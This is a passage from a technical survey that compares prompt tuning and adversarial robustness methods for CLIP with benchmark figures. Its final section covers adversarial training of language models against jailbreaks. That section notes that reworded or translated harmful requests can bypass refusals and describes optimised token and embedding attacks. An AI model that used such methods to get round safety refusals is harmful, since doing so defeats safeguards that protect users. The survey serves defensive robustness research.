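| New classes, EuroSAT | 64.1% | 54.7% | 60.0% |

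Compared with hand-written prompts, CoOp scored 13.4 points higher on the base classes and 11.0 points lower on the new ones, where it did worse on all 11 datasets. When the model had to choose among all the classes at once, CoOp averaged 65.6% and the hand-written prompts 65.2%, so training the prompts raised the average by only 0.4 points.

The failure occurs because the training loss depends only on how well the text vectors of the base classes match their images. New class names are combined with the same context vectors, but the loss does not change if the resulting text vectors match their images poorly. The shifted versions of ImageNet did not reveal this problem because they used the same class names as in tuning. ImageNet also had the smallest drop in accuracy on new classes, perhaps because a context that has to work for 500 varied classes cannot become very specialised.

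The comparison somewhat favours the hand-written prompts, because their wording had been adjusted for each dataset using all of its test classes, including the ones treated as new here.

### Prompts that depend on the image

CoCoOp, short for Conditional Context Optimization, adds a small network h that computes a vector from the image features and adds it to every context vector:

$$v_m(x)=v_m+h\big(I(x)\big)$$

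Training adjusts h and the original context vectors, 34,816 numbers in all, while CLIP stays frozen. Adapting the context to each image is meant to make it depend less on a particular set of classes. CoCoOp recovered 8.5 of the 11 points that CoOp had lost on new classes, but scored 2.2 points lower than CoOp on the base classes.

The extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues gave CoOp 60 context vectors, which made it almost as large as CoCoOp, and its accuracy on new classes fell from 67.9% to 65.3%. But *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) questions whether these prompts generalise because they use the image, and tests versions of CoCoOp that use other information in its place.

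CoCoOp still did worse than hand-written prompts on the new classes of seven datasets. It is also slow, because the text encoder has to process every class description again for each image. In one speed test it classified 15 images per second, compared with 1,344 for CoOp.

CoCoOp's advantage over CoOp is much smaller under distribution shift than on new classes. CoCoOp averaged 59.9% on the four ImageNet shifts, and CoOp averaged 59.3%. On DOSCO-2k, which tests familiar objects in changed surroundings, CoOp scored 73.3% with ViT-B/16, compared with 72.7% for CoCoOp and 67.2% for hand-written prompts.

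### Keeping prompts close to the frozen model

Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating Prompts*, treated the drop in accuracy on new classes as overfitting and added regularisation. They started from a model with trainable vectors in several layers of both encoders. As training went on, its accuracy on base classes rose while its accuracy on new classes fell. A developer with validation images from only the base classes would therefore see no reason to stop training.

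Their method, PromptSRC, penalises differences from the frozen model:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+10\,\|f_p-f\|_1+25\,\|g_p-g\|_1+\mathrm{KL}(q_p\,\|\,q)$$

Here f and g are the frozen model's image and text features, q is its list of class probabilities, and the subscript p marks the same quantities computed with the learned prompts. The method resembles the penalties on feature changes used in full fine-tuning. It averages g over 60 hand-written templates, such as "a photo of a" and its variants, to avoid tying the prompts to one phrase.

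PromptSRC also averages the prompts from all E training epochs:

$$\bar P=\sum_{t=1}^{E}w_tP_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{E}w_t=1$$

The weights w_t follow a bell curve. Early prompts get little weight because they have learned little, and the last ones get less weight than those in the middle because they are more specialised. Khattak and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Training | Base classes | New classes |
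|---|---|---|
| Prompts in both encoders, no regularisation | 84.2% | 71.8% |
| With penalties for differing from frozen CLIP | 84.2% | 75.4% |
| With averaging over epochs as well | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| With 60 templates as well | 84.3% | 76.1% |

The penalties account for 3.6 of the 4.3 points gained on new classes and did not reduce accuracy on base classes, so the unregularised prompts had lost accuracy on new classes without gaining any on base classes. Giving every epoch equal weight in the average would have raised accuracy on new classes to 76.5% but lowered it to 83.5% on base classes. PromptSRC took 9% longer to train than the unregularised version but was no slower to run.

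The two goals can still conflict when a single prompt must serve both. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which no loss for a single prompt clearly improved on a simple cosine-similarity penalty. The paper's method trains one prompt for the base classes and another for generalisation, then mixes their text features in a fixed proportion. This gave a better average balance between base and new classes than an earlier merging method, *MERGETUNE* (2026).

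### Image prompts and feature adapters

*MaPLe* (2022) also puts trainable vectors in both encoders, but computes the image encoder's vectors from the text encoder's, so the two adapt together. It reached 75.1% on new classes without PromptSRC's penalties, compared with 71.8% for separate prompts. However, the link between the encoders needs many more parameters, so MaPLe trains 3.55 million compared with PromptSRC's 46,000.

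Prompts can also go into the image input alone. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes visual prompting from another method with a similar name. Visual prompting changes the pixels, for example by adding the same trained pattern to every image. It can work even without access to the model's weights, because the developer can estimate a gradient by changing the pattern slightly in opposite directions and comparing the losses.

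Visual prompt tuning instead inserts trainable vectors P among the vectors that represent the image's patches:

$$Z=[x_{\text{cls}};\,P;\,x_1;\dots;x_N]$$

Here x_cls is the vector that collects information for the final prediction, and x₁ to x_N are the patches. The shallow version adds P only at the first layer, and the deep version adds new vectors at every layer. The usual version also trains a new output layer for a fixed set of classes, so it cannot recognise a new class from its name as CLIP can. It saves less memory than one might expect from the small number of trained parameters, because the gradient must still pass through the whole frozen network.

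Feature adapters work on the encoders' outputs. The survey *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives their general form as

$$v^*=v+\alpha\,\Phi(v)$$

where v is an image or text feature, Φ is a small trained network and α sets the size of the change. CLIP-Adapter is of this kind. Tip-Adapter stores the features of the labelled images and raises a class's score when a new image resembles its stored examples. MMA places adapters inside both encoders and connects them through a shared component, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamic Rank Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*.

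According to Wang and colleagues, adapters, like prompts, often improve accuracy on the base classes but reduce it on new ones.

### Gains over untuned CLIP

In *GLAD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared prompt tuning with LoRA on the same CLIP model. The table gives their figures, except those for MMA, which come from *MERGETUNE*.

| Method | What it trains | Base classes | New classes | Four ImageNet shifts |
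|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | Nothing | 69.3% | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| CoOp | Text prompt | 82.7% | 63.2% | 59.3% |
| CoCoOp | Image-dependent text prompt | 80.5% | 71.7% | 59.9% |
| MaPLe | Linked prompts in both encoders | 82.3% | 75.1% | 60.3% |
| PromptSRC | Regularised prompts in both encoders | 84.3% | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| MMA | Adapters in both encoders | 83.2% | 76.8% | not given |
| LoRA | Low-rank updates | 84.5% | 74.2% | 57.0% |
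| GLAD | Regularised low-rank updates | 85.1% | 76.7% | 60.8% |

The best methods gain about 15 points on base classes, but only 2 to 3 on new classes and about 3.5 on shifted images. Plain LoRA gains nothing on new classes or shifted images. GLAD and PromptSRC train different parts of the model but score less than a point apart, so regularisation seems to matter more than where the trained parameters are.

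GLAD's regulariser comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which applies the min-max idea of adversarial training to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes a second gradient there. GLAD removes any part of this second gradient that opposes the ordinary one, then averages the two. If the ordinary gradient is (1, 0) and the second is (−0.5, 1), the corrected second gradient is (0, 1) and the update uses (0.5, 0.5). Adding this step to LoRA raised accuracy on new classes from 74.2% to 76.6%.

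PromptSRC's average gain on new classes depends heavily on one dataset, EuroSAT, which has only ten classes, five of them new. PromptSRC is 9.9 points better than untuned CLIP on EuroSAT, which is almost half of its total gain across the eleven datasets. Its average gain on the other ten is 1.1 points, and on flowers it is 1.3 points worse than untuned CLIP.

*Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (2026) reports a gain of 1.55 points on new classes over leading earlier methods. *PPOM* (2026) needs no further training. It changes how a finished model processes image patches, which improves the average balance between base and new classes for CoOp, PromptSRC and two other methods.

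Researchers also take prompts tuned on ImageNet and apply them to the other ten datasets. CoOp averages 63.9% on this test, PromptSRC 65.8%, MaPLe 66.3% and GLAD 66.7%. These comparisons leave out untuned CLIP, so they rank the tuned methods but don't show whether tuning helped.

### Tuning choices and familiar test data

Gains of a few points could also come from how researchers choose settings. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that methods such as CLIP-Adapter and Tip-Adapter beat a simple linear baseline only when their settings were adjusted on the target task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* that the original Tip-Adapter's settings were chosen by a search on the test set.

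Li and colleagues measured the effect of one such setting. They classified images using a mixture of each class's text vector t and the average feature μ̂ of its labelled images:

$$p(\lambda)=\lambda\hat\mu+(1-\lambda)t$$

They compared three ways of choosing λ. Choosing it with the test labels gave the highest accuracy. Choosing it by leaving out one labelled training image at a time and predicting that image from the rest came within 0.9 points of that. A formula that minimises the error in the estimated class centre did 8.5 points worse. The formula gave almost no weight to the text, because CLIP's text vectors lie far from its image vectors. Most of that distance is the same for every class, so it has little effect on which class is closest.

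Two linear probes that needed no validation data beat even the mixture tuned on test labels, by an average of 1.9 and 1.5 points. These results are for classes with labelled images, and an ordinary linear probe cannot classify classes without them. But they show that tuning and the choice of baseline can change a result by as much as the best prompts gain on new classes.

The prompt papers have a similar problem. Khattak and colleagues compared design options for PromptSRC on the same 11 datasets they used for their main results. The choice of distance in the penalty changed accuracy on new classes by up to 0.5 points, and the way of averaging prompts changed it by up to 0.4. PromptSRC's average gain of 1.9 points is larger than either change, but without EuroSAT the gain falls to 1.1 points, and several such choices together could account for most of that.

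On shifted images, the gain of about 3.5 points over a single hand-written prompt is more consistent across test sets. But the linear probe tuned by Wang, Liu and Kong gained 3.1 points on the same four test sets, so most of the gain does not require learned prompts. The image encoder matters far more, since CLIP with hand-written prompts averages 40.6% on these test sets with a ResNet-50 and 57.2% with ViT-B/16.

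The "new" classes are also new only to the prompt. Untuned CLIP recognises them with 74.2% accuracy, so it must have learned a great deal about them in pretraining. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) tried to remove this knowledge before tuning. They shrank weights that matter more for the classes to be forgotten than for other data, then tuned the model on 1 to 16 labelled images of each forgotten class.

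CoOp's average accuracy across seven datasets fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. Even with 16 images per class, CoOp reached only 22.0% and PromptSRC 29.2%. SEPRES, a method designed for this setting, reached 76.9%, so 16 images per class were enough to learn the classes, but learning the usual prompts from them worked poorly.

The removal probably made the task harder than it would be with classes CLIP had never seen. Before tuning, the altered model was right only 0.035% of the time, which is worse than random guessing among 1,000 classes, so it had apparently learned to avoid the correct answers. But Kravets and colleagues found a similar trend in CLIP models trained from scratch without certain ImageNet classes. They tested learning from labelled examples, so their experiment does not show how much of the gain on new classes depends on pretraining. It does suggest that learned prompts mostly help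 CLIP use what it learned in pretraining, and that they would help much less with a subject missing from the pretraining data.

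## Adversarial training of pretrained image models with few trainable parameters

CLIP can classify many kinds of images without any tuning, but tiny changes to the pixels can make it misclassify an image. On ImageNet and 13 other datasets, a large CLIP model's accuracy fell from about 73% to zero when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255. Developers cannot run adversarial training on every dataset a user might have, so they usually train on attacked ImageNet pictures and test whether the model is also robust on other datasets, which is called zero-shot robustness. Results depend heavily on the attack budget ε, the most an attacker can change each pixel. It is usually between 1/255 and 4/255 for CLIP, compared with 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

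### Fine-tuning the whole image encoder

An early method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), comes from Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It freezes CLIP's text encoder T and trains the image encoder I to match each attacked image to the description of its class:

$$\min_I\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(I(x_i+\delta_i),T(t_{y_i}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(I(x_i+\delta_i),T(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

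Mao and colleagues' text-guided loss applies Mądry's min-max objective to CLIP's class probabilities instead of those from an ordinary output layer. Training with it raised accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also froze the image encoder and trained only a visual prompt. This worked less well than fine-tuning the encoder when the loss was text-guided, but better when the loss didn't use text.

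Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. The loss involves only the descriptions of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort an image's similarity to any other text. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the image vector, which can then change freely, although some systems built on CLIP use that length. Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. It keeps the vector of every attacked image close to the vector that the original encoder I₀ gives the clean image:

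$$\min_I\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|I(x_i+\delta_i)-I_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

The attacker may also choose δ = 0, so a low loss means that clean images stay close to their old vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity to any text changes by at most 2/‖I₀(x)‖ times the distance between the old and new vectors. For example, if the old vector has length 10 and the new one is 1 away from it, the similarity changes by at most 0.2. CLIP's similarity for a correct match is typically only about 0.3, so the vectors must be much closer than in this example for the bound to guarantee that a classification stays the same.

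Both methods update the image encoder's own weights. Two passes through ImageNet were enough and took about 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain CLIP. The table shows results for CLIP ViT-L/14 under two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Model and training budget | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | ImageNet, attack of 2/255 | Others, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
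| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 43.6% | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 43.1% | 16.6% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 60.6% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 52.4% | 45.9% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

TeCoA was much more robust than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it had used in training, but lost most of this lead on the other datasets. When training and testing both used 4/255, TeCoA led by 11 points on ImageNet and trailed by half a point on the others. That half point comes from PCAM, a dataset of tissue images in two classes. FARE scored 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what a model would get by giving every image the same answer. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31% at 4/255. FARE had a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, leading TeCoA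 by 7 points on the 13 datasets.

Robustness also transferred unevenly across datasets. Under attacks of 4/255, the FARE model trained at 4/255 scored 74.4% on STL-10, a set of everyday objects, but 12.7% on identifying car models and 2.6% on identifying aircraft models. On satellite images, its clean accuracy was 18.3%, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP.

The robust encoders can also replace CLIP's encoder inside larger systems. LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder, needed no retraining after the replacement. It produced a sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 attempts at 4/255 with the original encoder, and in none with the FARE or TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255. On four captioning and question-answering tests without attacks, its average score fell from 76.2 with the original encoder to 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA.

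### Training only the prompt

Li, Guan and colleagues froze both encoders and trained only the text prompt. Their method, Adversarial Prompt Tuning, appeared in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024). It places trainable vectors v before each class name, as in CoOp, and minimises

$$\min_v\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log p_v(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i)$$

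where p_v is CLIP's class probability with the learned prompt. Each training step runs three PGD steps against the current prompt and then updates v. In the smallest version, v is a single "word" of 512 numbers.

Changing a text prompt moves the class vectors without affecting how far an attack moves an image's vector. Li and colleagues found that their method could not effectively protect ordinary CLIP, so they started from an image encoder already trained with TeCoA. Most of the robustness therefore comes from the earlier training of the full encoder.

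One learned prompt word raised clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by 8.5 points at 4/255, averaged over 11 datasets. These gains were in-distribution, because each prompt was tuned on training images from the dataset used to test it. Tuning a separate prompt for each class on all the training data raised clean accuracy by 26.4 points and robust accuracy by 16.7. An adversarially trained linear probe was about as robust, with 27.5% accuracy at 4/255 compared with 27.0% for the prompts, but its clean accuracy was 4.5 points lower.

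The gains were much smaller on other data. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attacks of 4/255, after tuning on ImageNet. The four shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

| What was tuned | ImageNet | Average of four shifts | Ten datasets with other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 39.9% / 10.3% | 20.2% / 5.4% | 32.3% / 10.3% |
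| Visual prompt | 39.6% / 11.2% | 20.2% / 5.8% | 31.4% / 11.2% |
| Linear probe | 31.9% / 12.9% | 13.6% / 5.0% | not applicable |
| Learned text prompt | 40.8% / 12.3% | 20.9% / 6.4% | 32.5% / 12.1% |

The linear probe was the most robust method on ImageNet but the least robust under distribution shift. The learned prompt improved on the hand-written one everywhere, but by only 1.0 point of robust accuracy under distribution shift and 1.8 points on the ten new datasets. About two fifths of that 1.8-point gain came from one dataset of pet photographs.

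Prompts can do more if some of them are inside the image encoder, where they can change the image vectors. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, put trainable vectors in the first nine layers of both encoders and computed the text vectors from the image ones. Their method, FAP, starts from ordinary CLIP and trains on 16 images per class with a variant of the TRADES loss:

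$$\ell\big(p(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(1+\cos(z,\tilde z)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here z and z̃ are the vectors of the clean and attacked image. The factor 1 + cos(z, z̃), which TRADES does not have, lowers the loss as these vectors move apart. Zhou and colleagues added it because training without it tended to produce very weak attacks. A possible drawback is that the model can lower the loss by separating the vectors without making its predictions more stable. In their test at 1/255, however, the factor raised robust accuracy on new classes from 21.2% to 23.7%.

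They split the classes of 11 datasets in half, as in the CoCoOp tests, and attacked with 100-step PGD at 1/255:

| Prompts trained on attacked images | Base classes, clean | Base classes, 1/255 | New classes, clean | New classes, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder only | 31.7% | 14.4% | 30.4% | 13.4% |
| Both encoders, separate | 59.0% | 32.4% | 46.9% | 21.6% |
| Both encoders, linked (MaPLe) | 60.4% | 30.7% | 46.2% | 20.3% |
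| FAP | 70.5% | 38.1% | 49.6% | 21.9% |

FAP clearly did best on the base classes. On new classes, it was only 0.3 points more robust than separate prompts, far less than the standard deviation between runs (2.6 points for FAP and 3.9 for separate prompts). Raising λ did not solve this problem, as robustness on new classes peaked at 23.9% with λ = 2.5 and then fell to 20.6% with λ = 3.5, while clean accuracy also dropped.

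FAP's main advantage is that it needs little data and computing time. Tuned for 17 hours on one graphics card with 1.25% of ImageNet, it averaged 25.1% on other datasets at 1/255. An earlier visual prompt needed all of ImageNet and 50 days to reach 25.2%. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) also trains prompts for both encoders, but counters overfitting with a penalty that uses the frozen CLIP model as a guide, much as PromptSRC does for ordinary tuning.

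### A comparison of 1,440 configurations

CLIP is only one possible starting point. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained image networks with 5 to 90 million parameters. The study adapted each network to six small datasets, using two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES) and three protocols (full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs). This gave 1,440 configurations in total.

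All the training attacks had a limit of 4/255 per pixel. Of the five kinds of test, one used clean images, one used attacks with the same limit, and three were new. The new tests used attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change to 2.0, attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes to 75, and 11 common corruptions. Networks that did well on one kind of test usually did well on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8.

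Full fine-tuning for 50 epochs was the best protocol. Its top configuration, a ConvNeXt with ordinary supervised pretraining tuned with TRADES, averaged 66% over the six datasets and five kinds of test. The two protocols that need less compute, five epochs of full fine-tuning and linear probing, had best averages of roughly 41% and 43%. These averages include clean accuracy and accuracy under attacks with three different budgets, so they are useful for ranking configurations but don't measure robustness to a particular attack.

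Robust pretraining, which means adversarial training on ImageNet before adaptation, was best when resources were limited. The top three networks under each of the limited-resource protocols used robust pretraining. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best network with robust pretraining came ninth. This fits the results for text prompts. A linear probe needs an encoder that is already robust because it cannot repair fragile features, while longer full fine-tuning can change them.

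TRADES did better than plain adversarial training overall, and its advantage grew with network size. The two losses performed about equally on transformers, so most of the benefit was for convolutional networks and convolutional-transformer hybrids. Convolutional networks did best on all six datasets, although the study did not include very large transformers.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends switching to a different loss after robust pretraining, because the best robustly pretrained configuration switched losses on five of the six datasets. But all the robust pretraining used plain adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, and the benefit may have come from TRADES itself rather than from the switch.

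### Updating the weights that matter most

Linear probing was the only protocol in that study that trained few parameters. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, instead update a small share of the weights throughout the network. Their method, Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning, has three steps:

1. Run one epoch of adversarial training and record the average size of the gradient for each weight.
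2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest averages in the attention and feed-forward layers.
3. Fine-tune these weights on attacked images and keep all the others at their pretrained values.

They compared this method with full adversarial training and with rank-32 LoRA, all starting from a vision transformer (ViT-B) pretrained on ImageNet. The training attacks had a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

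| Dataset | Full training | LoRA | Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% / 41.2% | 79.5% / 38.6% | 82.6% / 41.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1% / 22.6% | 60.8% / 19.8% | 62.6% / 21.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58.8% / 14.9% | 55.5% / 4.9% | 54.4% / 14.3% |

The sparse method was about as robust as full training on ViT-B, though it lost 1.5 to 4.4 points of clean accuracy. On two other transformers, it was 2 to 3 points less robust than full training under the same attack on CIFAR-10. It was more robust than LoRA in every case, but the size of the difference is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give a single learning rate of 0.04 for their training, and LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. A poorly chosen rate could explain part of LoRA's very low score on Tiny-ImageNet.

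The choice of weights strongly affected robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at 8/255, the selected 5% reached 44.4% robust accuracy, compared with 11.9% for a random 5% and 25.4% for the 5% with the largest gradients on clean images. Using only 1% of the weights lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 41.6% to 40.8%.

The same networks were tested on shifted data. CINIC-10, like CIFAR-10.1, contains new photographs of CIFAR-10's classes, and the other three sets contain images corrupted at the highest strength. Each cell shows accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

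| Test set | Before adversarial tuning | Full training | LoRA | Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | not given | 72.8% / 25.1% | 66.5% / 27.1% | 70.0% / 28.2% |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet part | not given | 60.6% / 22.5% | 56.8% / 23.3% | 59.1% / 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 77.0% / 0.0% | 69.6% / 25.2% | 65.5% / 26.8% | 68.3% / 27.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 55.0% / 0.0% | 43.8% / 11.4% | 41.8% / 11.4% | 43.8% / 12.5% |
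| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 35.2% / 0.0% | 19.5% / 2.6% | 17.0% / 0.9% | 17.7% / 2.8% |

LoRA was less robust than full training on the original CIFAR-10 test set but more robust on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. The sparse method was the most robust on all five shifted sets. This is some evidence that small updates help robustness carry over to new images, but most of the differences are only 1 to 3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that updating fewer weights reduces robust overfitting. If so, early stopping might give full training a similar benefit.

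Without an attack, full training was at least as accurate as the two smaller updates on every shifted set. On corrupted images, the network was 7 to 16 points more accurate before any adversarial tuning than after full training. Kireev and colleagues had also found that adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255 slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images, so a developer who expects only bad weather or poor cameras has little reason to train with perturbations that large.

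The sparse method reduced peak memory by 15% compared with full training but saved no time, because each step still computes gradients for all the weights.

### Zero-shot robustness in 2026

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also uses the acronym SAFT, but its method is different from Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning. It generates training attacks using richer descriptions of each class, because images that fool CLIP when it compares them with one short description per class may not fool it when the descriptions are richer. The paper reports better zero-shot robustness than earlier methods on 16 datasets.

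Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain: Boosting Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-language Models*, replace ImageNet with a million image-text pairs from the web. Their method, AdvFLYP, adapts the idea behind FLYP to adversarial training, using CLIP's pretraining loss on attacked images. The full version also penalises changes in the image vectors and predictions. These are averages over 14 datasets for CLIP ViT-B/32:

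| Method | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

AdvFLYP with penalties was the most robust model in this comparison, but its accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. TGA-ZSR, which trains the model to attend to the parts of an image that match the text, seemed more robust than TeCoA until the researchers used AutoAttack, which reduced its accuracy from 37.9% to 0.1% at the same budget. This drop resembles the gradient masking found in early defences.

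Training on web data also reduced the dependence on ImageNet. Under PGD at 1/255, PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA that keeps predictions close to the original CLIP's, scored 39.4% on ImageNet, compared with 31.2% for AdvFLYP with penalties. But AdvFLYP with penalties had the higher average on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet at the same budget, with 20.6% compared with 19.7% for PMG-AFT.

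Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, return to ImageNet but change what the encoder must preserve. FARE penalises movement of the image vector equally in every direction. Matching the original predictions, as PMG-AFT does, protects only the directions that separate the listed classes. Their method, TRAG, slightly alters the word vectors of known descriptions and records how the text encoder's output moves. Directions in which it moves a lot probably reflect differences in meaning, so TRAG penalises movement of the image vector most in these directions:

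$$\Delta^\top M_x\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=r(x+\delta)-r_0(x)$$

Here r and r₀ are the new and original image vectors, scaled to length 1, and M_x sets the weight of the penalty in each direction. With two directions that both have weight 1, moving by 0.1 in either one adds a penalty of 0.01. If the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, the same movement adds a penalty of 0.018 in the first direction and 0.002 in the second.

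The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Each column uses the same budget in training and testing. AGFT trains on the original model's predictions instead of the labels.

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3% / 38.4% | 49.2% / 26.3% | 37.5% / 14.0% |
| FARE | 61.9% / 38.7% | 57.1% / 29.3% | 47.7% / 17.9% |
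| AGFT | 60.9% / 43.2% | 56.4% / 33.6% | 49.0% / 21.4% |
| TRAG | 63.7% / 44.4% | 59.6% / 35.1% | 54.6% / 22.2% |

TRAG's largest gain is in clean accuracy at 4/255. Its lead in robustness is small, and at 2/255 that lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.0 when ImageNet, the training dataset, is excluded. Cui and colleagues also report 29.3% robust accuracy for TGA-ZSR at 2/255, which is hard to reconcile with its near-zero score under AutoAttack at 1/255. Stronger attacks might therefore lower some of the other figures.

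Results for the same method also vary widely between studies. At 1/255, Cui and colleagues found that FARE scored 6 points more than TeCoA on clean images and about the same under attack, but Xing and colleagues found it 11 points less robust than TeCoA. The two studies used different datasets and training settings. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average robustness gain of 6.4 points over FARE at 1/255, which may be a large or small advance depending on how well that baseline was trained.

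Some test attacks may also be too weak to measure robustness. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), a paper on defences applied after deployment, TeCoA's accuracy on images of scenes was 17.2% without an attack and 17.8% under 10-step PGD at 1/255, whereas a successful attack would have lowered it.

Specialised classifiers remain far more robust on their own task. TRAG reached 41.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of up to 2/255, while the best ImageNet model on RobustBench reached 62.1% against perturbations twice as large (4/255).

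## Adversarial training of language models against unseen prompts

A language model that refuses a harmful request may still answer it when someone rewords it or translates it into a less common language. Adversarial training can prepare a model for some of these unfamiliar prompts, but the method has to change because text differs from images.

An attacker can change an image slightly by brightening a pixel, but can't make such small changes to text, because language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. With a list of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, and gradient steps cannot move smoothly from one to the next. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) considered it computationally infeasible to train on computer-optimised prompts. They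 trained on harmful prompts written by people instead, which gave little protection. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues trained on optimised prompts with a method called R2D2, but computing each attack took 2,570 passes through the model.

Adversarial training also has a different aim for language models than for image classifiers, which should give a picture the same label before and after an attack. A harmful request to a language model has no single correct answer, and the attacker may change its wording completely. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, therefore treat a prompt as a possible trigger for harmful content and require only that the answer be safe, whatever the prompt.

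### Attacking word vectors and internal activations

Before processing a token, a model turns it into a vector called an embedding, which can change by any amount. In continuous adversarial training, the attack changes these vectors instead of the words. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, take a harmful request x and shift its embeddings by δ, at most ε per token. Ten gradient steps choose the shift that makes a particular harmful answer more likely. The model then learns by minimising

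$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\ +\ \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\ \underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

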